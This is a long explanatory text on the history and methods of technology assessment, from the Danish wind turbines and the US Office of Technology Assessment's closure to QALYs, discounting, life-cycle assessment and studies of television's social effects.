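By the time a citizens' panel meets, engineers may already have settled most of a technology's design. In the Netherlands, Arie Rip and Johan Schot built on a 1984 government policy paper to develop constructive technology assessment, in which users, critics and others take part while the design can still change. Their 1997 article described several ways to do this. A government can set a standard that existing products do not meet, which forces companies to invent something better. It can protect a small market, such as one town's electric buses, where people learn from using a new technology before it has to compete. Somebody can also bring designers, users and critics together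 regularly.

The Danish wind turbine is a well-documented example. Ulrik Jørgensen and Peter Karnøe told its history in *Managing Technology in Society* (1995), a volume on constructive assessment that Rip and Schot edited with Thomas Misa. In the late 1970s small Danish firms, some of which made farm machinery, began selling turbines to farmers and local cooperatives. If the brakes failed in a storm, the rotor could spin ever faster until it broke apart. In 1978 the owners formed an association. They exchanged reports of breakdowns, published figures on each make's performance, and pressed the manufacturers to fit a second, independent brake. A national test station also checked the designs, and buyers could get a subsidy only for a turbine it had approved.

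The runaway rotor was an unintended effect, and the owners' reports helped manufacturers correct it within a few years, while turbines were still small and few. Collingridge had wanted this kind of early correction. Danish turbines became known for reliability, and by the mid-1980s they made up about half of the new turbines installed in California, then the largest market.

Nobody had planned this as a constructive assessment. Historians recognized it as one afterwards, so it is unclear whether an assessor could produce the same result on purpose. Danish subsidies and Californian tax credits also helped. Many owners lived near their turbines, so they had reason to complain about the noise and danger. A users' association could not have included the people whom asbestos or CFCs would harm decades later.

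Rip and his colleagues later organized workshops on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Researchers, companies and other groups discussed written scenarios of how a product might develop and who might resist it. Reports on such workshops usually describe what participants learned, and less often describe resulting changes to a product. Companies may also withhold their most important plans when competitors are present.

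Critics of a technology have a more serious reason for caution, because people who help to improve it may find it hard to say that nobody should build it. Congress stopped the supersonic transport project, whereas a constructive assessment might have led to a quieter aircraft. The organizers usually decide whom to invite, and a company can cite the critics' presence as a sign of public approval even if it ignores what they said.

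### Assessment in real time

In 2002 David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed "real-time technology assessment", in which social scientists work alongside a research programme from the start. Their plan had four parts. Researchers would study earlier technologies that resembled the new one, map who was doing what research and why, follow how the media and the public were responding, and work with scientists and others to examine the choices still open in light of the findings. The first part revived the case studies that the Academy of Sciences panel had abandoned in 1969. For nanotechnology, the quarrel over genetically modified food was an obvious case.

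From 2005 the National Science Foundation paid for a centre at Arizona State University that applied the plan to nanotechnology. One of its projects placed social scientists and philosophers in laboratories. Erik Fisher had tried this earlier at the University of Colorado, where he regularly asked engineers what decision they were facing, what they were taking into account, what alternatives they had and what might follow. He reported that these conversations contributed to practical changes, including a different catalyst for making carbon nanotubes. Researchers then repeated the exercise in laboratories in several countries.

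In this approach, assessors look for unintended effects repeatedly and the people in the laboratory make small corrections as they learn, so nobody has to forecast what the finished technology will do. If an effect can become visible at any time, assessors who look every five years will find it two and a half years late on average, while those who look every year will find it six months late. The two years saved are a large improvement for an effect that appears soon after people start using a product. With asbestos, whose cancers take about 30 years to appear, looking every year would shorten the total delay only from 32.5 years to 30.5.

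The evidence for this method is also thin. A scientist who says the questions were useful might have made the same decision without them, and few studies used laboratories without an embedded observer as a comparison. The observer can influence which catalyst a laboratory chooses or how it disposes of waste, but the scientists there do not decide whether a government spends a billion dollars on nanotechnology, and they may not know what a manufacturer will later do with their results.

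### Why Congress closed OTA

When Guston and Sarewitz wrote, the United States had been without an assessment office for seven years. OTA had a difficult start. Erica Goldman recounts in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that by 1977 its first director had resigned, the Republican vice chairman had left the board, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Some board members had their own aides working inside it. The board then withdrew from hiring and choosing advisory panels, and Gibbons kept the office out of partisan disputes. Goldman thinks it took most of a decade to build trust.

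Some Republicans never accepted OTA as neutral. In 1984 it published a paper questioning whether President Reagan's planned missile defence would work, and refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw it. Goldman treats the refusal as proof of OTA's independence, but Senator Jesse Helms drew the opposite conclusion. In 1988 he said OTA was "obsessed" with proving that the programme was misguided and dangerous, the same year that an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player". Even a correct technical judgement could look partisan when only one party liked it. The Democrats had also controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, which made the charge of bias easier to believe, even though the parties had equal numbers on OTA's board.

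According to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA's budget rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, though adjusted for inflation, it peaked in 1992. Congress limited the permanent staff to 143 from 1985, and OTA also hired many contractors. It produced about 750 publications in all, including full assessments, short background papers and workshop proceedings.

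In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress on a promise to shrink the government. Ron Packard, a California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, proposed ending OTA's funding. He conceded that the office had "done a good job" and employed good professionals, but argued that the General Accounting Office (GAO), the Congressional Research Service and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work.

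Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, while the research service was busy with members' requests. Both were also likely to lose funding or get more duties. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed a compromise that would have moved most of OTA's people into the research service, with 50 fewer jobs and $15 million instead of $22 million. The House adopted a transfer of this kind, but the Senate's appropriations committee objected that a merger would substantially harm the research service. Congress dropped the transfer and gave OTA $3.6 million to close down.

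The best-founded criticism of OTA was probably that its reports were slow. Some took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that they often arrived well after Congress had decided. The delay came partly from practices that people praised, such as including opposing views on panels and sending drafts to as many as 100 reviewers. But OTA's staff gave briefings and testimony while a study was under way, so committees did not always have to wait for the printed report.

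Packard's charge of duplication looks weaker in hindsight, because other bodies did little to replace OTA after it closed. Congress briefly asked the National Academies for more studies, then returned to its earlier level of use, and GAO published no technology assessment until 2002. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2006 that the Academies also do a different job, since they bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, while many members of Congress want to see the options and their drawbacks and choose for themselves.

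Goldman offers another explanation, that OTA closed because too few members of Congress had ever used it. This is plausible because, under the 1972 rules, only a committee chairman, the board or the director could start a study. Most of the 535 members could not order one, so the office had few personal defenders when it needed votes. But lack of use cannot be the whole explanation, because the House had been willing to keep OTA's functions in another agency.

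The Congressional Research Service says that Richard Sclove, in a later report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, criticized OTA for overlooking social effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, and for not explaining when one technology would set off a cascade of further changes. Coates had put these higher-order effects at the centre of the field. They do not appear among the arguments that the research service quotes from the 1995 debate, in which members argued mainly about money and overlap.

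### What GAO took over

Congress began to rebuild some of this capacity in 2001, when it set aside up to $500,000 of GAO's budget for a trial assessment. GAO chose to assess the use at the border of biometrics, the identification of people by fingerprints, faces and other physical features. It consulted 35 outside experts, including some on privacy and civil liberties, and published the report in November 2002. A second assessment, on cybersecurity, followed in 2004. That year the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a larger assessment centre, and GAO did not get a permanent assessment function until Congress provided $2.5 million for 2008.

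GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year. OTA's total of about 750 includes much shorter work, so the two totals are not directly comparable. In 2019 GAO formed a team for science and technology assessment, which started with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140. The team also audits federal science programmes and gives technical advice, so not all of its staff write assessments.

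Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) argued that this team gave lawmakers the impartial advice they needed when they turned to the semiconductor industry. By 2020, however, Congress had not given GAO statutory authority to conduct technology assessments, and had instead directed the work through reports attached to spending bills. The team also depends on the budget of GAO, an auditor whose findings often annoy the government. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's funding, according to CSRL's *OTA*, a page from an advocacy group that wants the old office back. The cut did not become law, but it would have threatened both the assessments and the audits.

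### Clarke's criticism of official guidance

In June 2026 Clarke argued that official assessment had come to focus on the benefits of technology. The main evidence was GAO's 2021 handbook, where Clarke found the word "risk" once in 60 pages and "safeguards" not at all. "Mitigation" appeared often, but in connection with "challenges", which Clarke took to mean obstacles to a technology's adoption. On this reading, when a GAO team recommends mitigating a challenge, it is helping the technology to spread and only incidentally protecting people from it.

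Clarke also objected to whom GAO consults. For a 2017 assessment of the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet), GAO brought 27 experts to two meetings over 18 months. One came from the Consumer Technology Association, which represents manufacturers, and one from the Internet Society. Clarke found no evidence of meaningful consultation with consumer advocates or the public, although the report was largely about products for the home.

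Clarke judged the *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), slightly more favourably. Clarke welcomed its list of values, including human rights, privacy and equity, and its mention of participatory assessment. But it has only one substantial paragraph on technology assessment and gives the purpose as informing public opinion. It also strongly favours non-binding rules. Clarke concluded that both bodies treat the public as people to persuade.

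Counting words is a crude test. GAO could reply that its definition of technology assessment covers both good and bad effects, and that a "challenge" can be a harm, such as a loss of privacy. GAO asked experts about loss of privacy in its first assessment. Clarke's point about participation is harder to answer, because it concerns who took part. Experts can describe a risk to consumers, but consumers may object to different things, as the Danish panel of 1992 did when it objected to engineered pets.

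Clarke's contrast between GAO and a more open OTA is less convincing. The 1977 OTA passage Clarke quotes mostly describes hearings, where interested parties testify. Former OTA staff still disagree about how open the office was. One called the charge that it neglected citizens "outrageous". Another, Fred Wood, said that participation was a basic principle but meant involving representatives of organized groups, and that the balance was not always fair.

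### The bill of October 2026

Congress never repealed the Act of 1972, so it could reopen OTA at any time by funding it and appointing a board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the Senate removed it. Duffany (2025) recounts in *Bring back the OTA* that Mark Takano, a California Democrat, also introduced a bill that year to rename and reform the office. Fifty Democrats and one Republican co-sponsored it. Takano asked for $6 million again in 2024, in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*. That would have funded a small office, since OTA's last full budget was $33.4 million in 2019 prices and even its first was $8.6 million.

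On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced a new version, H.R. 10946, with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. The bill would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Takano said that Congress could not go on "flying blind" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*, 2026).

According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the bill would require the office to answer questions within two weeks, report on important trends in science and technology, and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies for up to one year. The bill specifies no funding. Takano introduced it about two months before the end of the congressional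 session in early January 2027, and there was no report of a vote by early December. If the bill does not pass before the session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, was seeking sponsors for two alternatives to reviving OTA. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's assessment team permanent by law. Its *Tech CONNECT Act* (2026) would create a science and technology adviser to help congressional offices find and use existing expertise. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a policy paper from Harvard's Ash Center, favors both strengthening GAO and reviving OTA, with a different speciality for each.

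The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question for Congress in 2019, originally proposed the adviser. It found that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings by 63% over a similar period. Producing more assessments will not help much if few people have time to read them. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, said that reviving OTA would not be a terrible idea, but noted that Congress had chosen not to do so for nearly 25 years.

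Supporters think AI has changed the situation. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn describes AI companies' lobbyists offering lawmakers draft bills. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member of Congress who receives such a bill needs to know whether anyone could detect the danger in time, and the company is a poor source for the answer. Senator Bartlett made a similar complaint in 1963 about Congress's reliance on government scientists.

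Goldman, who also supports a new office, thinks it will last only if many members use it. She cites Harvard research that found advice has to be credible, legitimate and relevant to the decision, and that efforts to improve one of these usually harm the others. OTA's long reviews made its reports more credible but less timely. Answers in two weeks would come sooner, but they would be less credible. A good scientist can summarize existing knowledge in that time, but can hardly trace an indirect effect that nobody has studied. In *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the Federation of American Scientists expects the office to write longer assessments as well. Those would need permanent staff and a budget, because a scientist on one year's leave would be gone before an 18-month study was finished.

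## Measuring side effects and long-term effects since 1975

Coates's television chain contained no measurements. Since about 1975, economists, engineers and health researchers have developed or refined several ways to measure side effects and delayed effects. These methods all address the main concern of technology assessment, but they may not all descend from it, because people can notice the same problem independently. Better evidence of descent would be an office or a group of people that worked on both technology assessment and the later method, or a text in which the method's users explain where they got it. By that standard, only health technology assessment clearly descends from technology assessment.

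| Method | What it measures | Origin | Relation to technology assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health technology assessment | Benefits, harms and costs of treatments | OTA's health programme, 1975 | Descends from it, but borrowed its main ratio from health economics |
| Discounting | The value today of later costs and benefits | Finance and public works | Assessors borrowed it |
| Life-cycle assessment | A product's environmental burdens | Packaging studies in industry, 1969 | Arose separately |
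| ITU-T L.1480 | A digital service's effect on greenhouse gas emissions | Telecommunications standards, 2022 | Mostly separate, with similar vocabulary |
| Statistical study of past technologies | What changed where a technology arrived | Economics | Arose separately |

### Health technology assessment

In February 1975 a Senate committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether anyone should have to justify costly new medical technologies before they came into general use. OTA set up a health programme that year and hired David Banta, a physician, to work on the question. Clyde Behney later joined him. In *Office of Technology Assessment health program*, Banta and Behney (2009) recall that the first report dealt with social impacts. It listed questions about what a technology would mean for the patient, the family and society, using as an example an artificial heart that the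 National Institutes of Health had assessed in 1973. The report had little visible effect, which Banta and Behney suggest was because few people were interested in social issues or because it tried to cover too many.

The next report, on efficacy and safety, was far more influential. It discussed 17 cases, including mammography and hysterectomy, and found that reliable information on whether treatments worked was often hard to find. It also described assessment as four steps: choose a technology, test it, combine the results of the available studies, and pass the conclusion to people who can act on it. Programmes in many countries adopted this model, which did not require assessors to consider indirect effects on families or society.

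*Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology* says OTA's work helped persuade Congress to create a National Center for Health Care Technology in 1978. The centre lasted only until 1981, but OTA kept influencing what the government paid for. Medicare did not cover preventive care in the 1970s. In 1979 OTA calculated that vaccinating older people against pneumococcal disease was cost-effective. Merck Sharp and Dohme, which made a vaccine, put the report in a special cover and took it to every congressional office. Congress then voted to have Medicare cover the vaccine. A critic pointed out that Medicare still did not cover the more important influenza vaccine, so OTA analysed that too, and Congress eventually added it.

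Banta and Behney ran the programme, so their account is not neutral, and Merck's lobbying may have had more influence than the analysis. But Medicare did not add services that OTA found were not cost-effective, such as cholesterol screening, which suggests that the results had some influence.

### Cost per quality-adjusted life year

Health economists now usually measure effectiveness in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They give each year of life a weight, from 1 for full health down to 0 for a state as bad as death. The weights usually come from surveys in which people compare states of health. Two years at a weight of 0.5 count as one QALY. To compare a new treatment with an old one, the analyst divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs:

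(cost of new − cost of old)/(QALYs with new − QALYs with old)

Suppose the old treatment costs $20,000 and gives a patient five years at a weight of 0.6, or 3 QALYs. The new one costs $50,000 and gives six years at 0.75, or 4.5 QALYs. The ratio is

(50,000 − 20,000)/(4.5 − 3) = $20,000 per QALY

An insurer can compare this figure with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. For about two decades the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, generally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

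Economists had developed the QALY outside OTA in the late 1960s and 1970s. Milton Weinstein and William Stason explained the measure to doctors in an influential 1977 article. They were among the many researchers OTA commissioned to write case studies on cost-effectiveness.

The ratio depends on whose costs the analyst counts. Suppose the new treatment lets the patient live at home, and his daughter loses $45,000 in earnings while looking after him. The insurer pays none of this, so for the insurer the treatment still costs $20,000 per QALY. If the analyst counts the daughter's loss, the extra cost is $75,000 and the ratio rises to $50,000 per QALY.

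An analyst can include lost earnings by taking a wider view of costs, but some effects do not fit into the ratio. In the 1970s the National Academy of Sciences examined the broad implications of choosing a child's sex. Parents in several Asian countries later used ultrasound to do this, and fewer girls were born. Calculating the QALYs that ultrasound gives pregnant women and their babies would not show the shortage of girls.

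### How the wider effects dropped out

Banta wrote in *What is technology assessment?* (2009) that the links between health technology assessment and the older field of technology assessment were "more-or-less lost" after the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995. But by his own account, health technology assessment began to narrow much earlier. Congress was worried about spending, and so were the Swedish parliament and hospitals when a Swedish economist studied the cost-effectiveness of the CT scanner in the 1970s. Banta's interests also mattered, since his main concern, he wrote in *Some Conclusions from My Life in Health Technology Assessment* (2018), had always been whether treatments work. OTA still gave social values a chapter in its 1982 report on medical assessment.

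Official definitions remain broad. *Ethics domains in full health technology assessment reports* quotes one that covers a technology's "direct and indirect consequences". According to the surveys it cites, all reports cover clinical effects and more than 85% cover economic ones, but only 52 to 65% cover ethical, legal and social effects. These percentages don't measure how thoroughly the reports addressed each subject.

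Part of the difficulty is a lack of methods. In *Changing The Focus*, Llinàs-Mallol, Estrada Sabadell and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted standard for analysing ethical, legal, social and organizational issues. They reviewed the literature on each type of issue for two of their own reports. *Framework for Systematic Identification of Ethical Aspects of Healthcare Technologies* sorts the 12 items on the Swedish assessment agency's list into four themes, one of which is long-term ethical consequences. Such a list can prompt a team to look for effects such as a shortage of girls, much as MITRE's checklists did in the 1970s. But it does not produce a figure that officials can compare with $20,000 per QALY, so they may give it less weight.

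The two fields are now so separate that Ladikas, Hahn and Huang (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Technology Assessment, Responsible Research and Innovation*, excluded the phrase "health technology assessment" from their search for papers on technology assessment. Goodman (2025), in *Defining early health technology assessment*, wants to restore the connection. Some health assessors now evaluate a treatment while its developers can still change it, an idea Goodman traces to the technology assessment of the 1960s and 1970s, quoting that field's early definition in support.

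### Discounting

Discounting converts a future cost or benefit into its value today. If r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years, then

present value = future value/(1 + r)^t

The present value of a delayed effect depends heavily on the discount rate. The table shows the present value of a $1 billion harm that will occur in 50 years, at several official rates.

| Discount rate | Value today | Where governments have used it |
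|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 million | Early US guidance on regulation |
| 7% | $34 million | US guidance since 1992, except under the 2023 revision |
| 3.5% | $179 million | Britain |
| 3% | $228 million | US guidance of 2003, alongside 7% |
| 2% | $372 million | US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn |

At 7%, preventing this harm would not be worth $40 million today. At 2%, it would be worth more than nine times as much.

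Discounting is much older than technology assessment. Lenders have calculated compound interest for centuries, and federal engineers compared the costs and benefits of dams long before 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate for the Corps of Engineers* (2003) describes how the Corps made such comparisons for water projects, which involve trade-offs between present and future generations. Technology assessors borrowed the method. The National Cancer Institute lists cost-benefit analysis among the techniques they used, and the 1977 hail suppression team reported the benefits of suppression as present values.

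The formula gives a weight only to harms that somebody has already predicted and priced.

### Which rate?

The main argument for a high discount rate is that money has other uses. If a company can earn 7% a year after inflation, $34 million invested today will grow to $1 billion in 50 years. If the government makes the company spend $40 million today to prevent $1 billion of harm then, people in 50 years will be poorer than if the company had invested the money and compensated them. The argument depends on that compensation, but nobody has to set the money aside or pay it to the people harmed, and money may be a poor substitute for some losses, such as an extinct species.

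Regulations also reduce what people can consume now. Many economists therefore prefer a discount rate based on how willing people are to give up consumption today for more later, which they estimate from the return on safe savings. This rate is usually lower, around 2 or 3%. A more exact method, the shadow price of capital, first converts lost investment into the consumption it would have produced. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, accepts this method as correct in theory but doubts that agencies could apply it consistently.

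People's own impatience is a poor guide when the benefits go to later generations. "No one is impatiently waiting to be born," a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University points out. The alternative is to build the rate from explicit judgements, using a formula based on the work of the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is the rate at which welfare counts for less simply because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. According to Cordes, Britain sets ρ at 1.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%. The choice of ρ is an ethical judgment that the formula cannot settle. Someone who thought that a person born in 2076 should count as much as one alive today would set ρ to 0 and get 2%.

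Uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use a lower rate for more distant effects. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A dollar in 50 years is then worth 61 cents or 3 cents today. The average is 32 cents, which is what a single rate of 2.3% would give. After 100 years the equivalent rate is 1.7%, and after 200 years it is 1.4%, because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average by then. Cordes objects that the size of this decline depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the possible rates.

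Economists agree more on an acceptable discount rate than on the reasons for it. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts and found that over three-quarters would accept a rate of 2%, though not necessarily as their first choice. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey formula. The rates they recommended ranged from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27%, according to a working paper by Drupp and colleagues.

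### Current US guidance

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, first used a discount rate of 10% and lowered it to 7% in 1992. Its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, told agencies to use both 7% and 3%. Cordes treats the 7% as an after-tax return, which would correspond to a market interest rate of about 14%, and considers that too high for this century. But the circular describes the 7% as a pre-tax return, so the comparable market rate is nearer 10%, which weakens the objection.

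In 2023 OMB proposed a discount rate of 1.7%. Cordes, one of its eight reviewers, replied that central banks had held interest rates down for much of the period OMB had used, and suggested 3%, with 2% and 4 or 5% as alternatives. Viscusi also asked for a higher rate in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*. In November OMB settled on 2%. The average return on Treasury securities over 30 years was 1.7% after inflation, and OMB added 0.3 percentage points because it now preferred a different measure of inflation (OMB, *Circular A-4 Appendix*, 2023). The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported that the rate for distant effects fell in stages, from 2% for the years up to 2079 to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172.

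The new circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025 the White House ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. The rates that OMB (2026) issued in March 2026 are for leasing and cost-effectiveness studies and do not apply to regulations.

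Agencies therefore again report the value of the $1 billion harm as $34 million and $228 million. When a rule has important effects on later generations, the 2003 circular allows but does not require them to add a calculation at a lower rate. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from an environmental advocacy group, objects that the 2% rate had made policies that protect future generations look much more favourable. The rate did have that effect, but this does not show that 2% is correct. A case for a lower rate needs evidence about returns or an ethical judgement about later generations.

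### Life-cycle assessment

Many of a product's effects occur at a mine, a power station or a rubbish dump that the buyer never sees. Life-cycle assessment (LCA) adds up these effects. It began in industry in 1969, when Coca-Cola, to help it choose its packaging, paid the Midwest Research Institute to compare drinks containers by the resources they used and the waste they produced. The study's method came from accounting for materials and energy. Daddario's subcommittee was holding hearings on technology assessment in the same year, but the two efforts had different clients and purposes, so LCA very probably arose separately.

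In a life-cycle assessment (LCA), the analyst first chooses a unit of service, such as delivering 1,000 litres of drink, so that a bottle refilled 20 times can be compared fairly with a can. The analyst then lists the materials, energy and emissions at every stage from raw material to disposal, converts these into impacts such as global warming, and checks how far the result depends on the assumptions. Ordinary LCA adds emissions together regardless of when they occur, which amounts to a discount rate of zero.

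Analysts can decide which burdens to count in two ways. In an attributional assessment, the analyst assigns a product its share of the burdens from existing production. In a consequential assessment, the analyst estimates how a particular decision would change total burdens. The consequential version is closer to technology assessment because it includes other people's reactions to the decision.

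A website for second-hand clothes shows the difference. Suppose that making a new jacket produces 20 kg of carbon dioxide, and delivering a used one produces 2 kg. An attributional assessment gives the used jacket a footprint of 2 kg, a tenth of the new one's. Someone might conclude that selling 100 used jackets saves 1,800 kg. The consequential calculation could look like this:

| What happens | Change in emissions (kg) |
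|---|---|
| The website delivers 100 used jackets | +200 |
| Buyers go without 40 new jackets, and would not otherwise have bought the other 60 | −800 |
| Sellers spend the money on 25 extra new jackets | +500 |
| Total | −100 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a realistic pattern. If the sellers bought 35 extra jackets instead of 25, the website would raise emissions by 100 kg.

### Rebound effects

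The jackets that buyers would not otherwise have bought are a direct rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. The sellers' new purchases are an indirect rebound effect, in which people spend the money they gain or save on other things. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described the problem in 1865, about a century before technology assessment began, when he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal.

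Economists usually express the rebound as the share of the expected saving that disappears:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving/expected saving)

For the jackets this is 1 − 100/1,800, or 94%. Measured effects are usually smaller. Steve Sorrell and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2009 and concluded that the direct rebound for household energy services in rich countries was generally below 30%. Indirect rebound is harder to measure, because a family can spend its petrol savings on almost anything, such as a flight.

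### Digital services and ITU-T L.1480

In 2022 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published ITU-T L.1480, a standard method for estimating how digital services change greenhouse gas emissions in other sectors. It covers three orders of effect. First-order effects come from making, running and disposing of the equipment. Second-order effects come from using the service, as when a video meeting replaces a flight. Higher-order effects occur through changes in "consumption patterns, lifestyles, and value systems", according to the definition quoted in *Understanding the indirect effects of interactive systems within systems of systems* (Bornes, Letondal and Vingerhoeds, 2024).

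L.1480's terms resemble Coates's, but it numbers effects differently. For Coates, the first-order effect of television was entertainment at home. Under L.1480, it would be the emissions from the set and its electricity, which the 1971 chain leaves out. The standard also covers a narrower range of effects, so a divorce would count only if two homes produced more emissions than one.

Specialists disagree about the boundaries between orders of effects. Bornes and colleagues call rebound effects second-order, although these effects are higher-order by the definition they quote.

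Similar vocabulary does not show that the standard came from technology assessment, but the fields shared some people. Lorenz Hilty, a computer scientist who helped develop the study of digital technology's indirect environmental effects, also led a 2003 assessment of pervasive computing for Switzerland's technology assessment office.

Under L.1480, the assessor draws a consequence tree, which looks much like Jones's impact tree of 1972. Bornes and colleagues object that a tree cannot show a consequence that becomes a cause, and that it does not show which branches are large. Their alternative is a simulation tool called Magnitude, which borrows stocks, flows and delays from system dynamics. In their example, a clothing company's staff, environmental economists and sociologists together draw the influences between variables such as the number of users and the amount people give to charity.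 Donations matter because people who can sell their old clothes may stop giving them away. The group then takes numbers from published studies, the company's records, surveys or expert opinion, and compares possible remedies, such as showing buyers the nearest items first.

Bornes and colleagues tried the approach in two workshops with professional designers and report that the participants were engaged. That is encouraging for a tool meant to help people think, but it doesn't show that the tool is accurate. The researchers also want companies to monitor what happens after a change and correct the model, which would test it properly. Until someone does this, the results depend on the same kind of judgement as those of the KSIM models of the 1970s.

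### Testing the television chain

Researchers can use records of a technology already in use to check whether its supposed effects occurred. Economists have studied television this way in Indonesia, the United States and Brazil, and their results are relevant to several links in Coates's chain. Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, call such quantitative work "a parallel development" to the ethical and social study of technology. The Indonesian study fits this description because it examined a question raised by the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Bowling Alone* (2000) blamed television for part of the decline in American community life.

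All three studies compare places that got better or earlier reception with places that did not. For example, suppose turnout falls from 50% to 46% in a city that gets television, and from 48% to 46% in a similar city that does not. Turnout falls by 4 points in the first city and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of television is a fall of 2 points. The method works only if turnout in both cities would have changed by the same amount without television.

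Benjamin Olken (2009) studied television's effects in more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Mountains block television signals to some villages but not to others at a similar distance from the transmitter, so Olken could compare villages with better and worse reception. For each extra channel a village received, people spent about a quarter of an hour more a day on television and radio, the village had about 7% fewer kinds of social group, and adults attended about 11% fewer group meetings. People in villages with better reception also said they trusted others less. But Olken found no effect on the discussions at village meetings or on how much money went missing from a local road project.

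Matthew Gentzkow (2006) estimated television's effect on voter turnout by using its uneven arrival in American cities in the 1940s and 1950s. The Second World War and then a government freeze on new licences, from 1948 to 1952, delayed many stations. Cities that got television early tended to be larger and richer, so Gentzkow adjusted for such differences. Each decade of television lowered turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2 percentage points. Gentzkow concluded that television accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s.

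Alberto Chong and Eliana La Ferrara (2009) compared Brazilian census data from 1970, 1980 and 1991 as the Globo television network spread across the country. After the signal reached an area, the share of women who were separated or divorced rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Globo may have expanded first into places that were already changing, so Chong and La Ferrara also controlled for factors that could have influenced where it expanded.

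| Link in Coates's chain | Evidence from the three studies |
|---|---|
| Home entertainment leads people to go out less | Supported in Java, where people attended fewer meetings |
| Neighbours then know each other less well | Partly supported by lower trust in Java, although trust is not the same as acquaintance |
| Neighbours find it harder to act together | Mixed: no effect on the Javanese road project, but lower turnout in the United States |
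| Family members rely more on one another | Not tested |
| The strain leads to divorce | Not tested; television and divorce rose together in Brazil, perhaps for another reason |

The American and Brazilian results probably came about in a different way from the one Coates described. Gentzkow found that people with television read fewer newspapers and knew less about politics, which would lower turnout even if they saw their neighbours as often as before. For Brazil, Chong and La Ferrara pointed to the content of Globo's soap operas, in which most of the leading female characters had no children and about a quarter were unfaithful. Viewers may have come to see divorce as more acceptable, whether or not they were isolated. Coates could therefore have been right that television would contribute to divorce but wrong about the reason. If so, a government that opened more clubs to prevent the divorces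 would have achieved little.

Multiplying the three results also would not give the strength of the whole chain, because they come from different countries and decades, and one concerns an extra channel while the others concern television's first arrival. A village that already has several channels may react to another one quite differently from a town seeing television for the first time.

The method also misses any effect that reaches every place at once. If national advertising had changed family life equally in cities with and without television, comparing those cities would not reveal the change. These results also appeared 35 to 38 years after Coates published the chain, too late to serve as an early warning. Assessors can shorten the wait if they measure the outcomes they are worried about before a new technology arrives, then record where and when it does.

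## Assessing the effects of digital systems and AI

Television reached American cities at different times, so economists could compare cities that had it with cities that did not yet have it. A new AI model can reach users in most countries on the day a company releases it. This leaves assessors with fewer unaffected places to compare with affected ones, and less time between the first sign of a problem and widespread use.

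Governments and companies now use algorithmic impact assessments to study particular automated systems. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes these as practices for establishing who is accountable and "rendering visible the harms caused by algorithmic systems". Of Coates's three adjectives, "unintended" is still common. "Indirect" now often describes people instead of causes. An indirect stakeholder is someone affected by a system they don't use, such as a job applicant's family. Assessments now mostly describe how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it, instead of whether it is "delayed".

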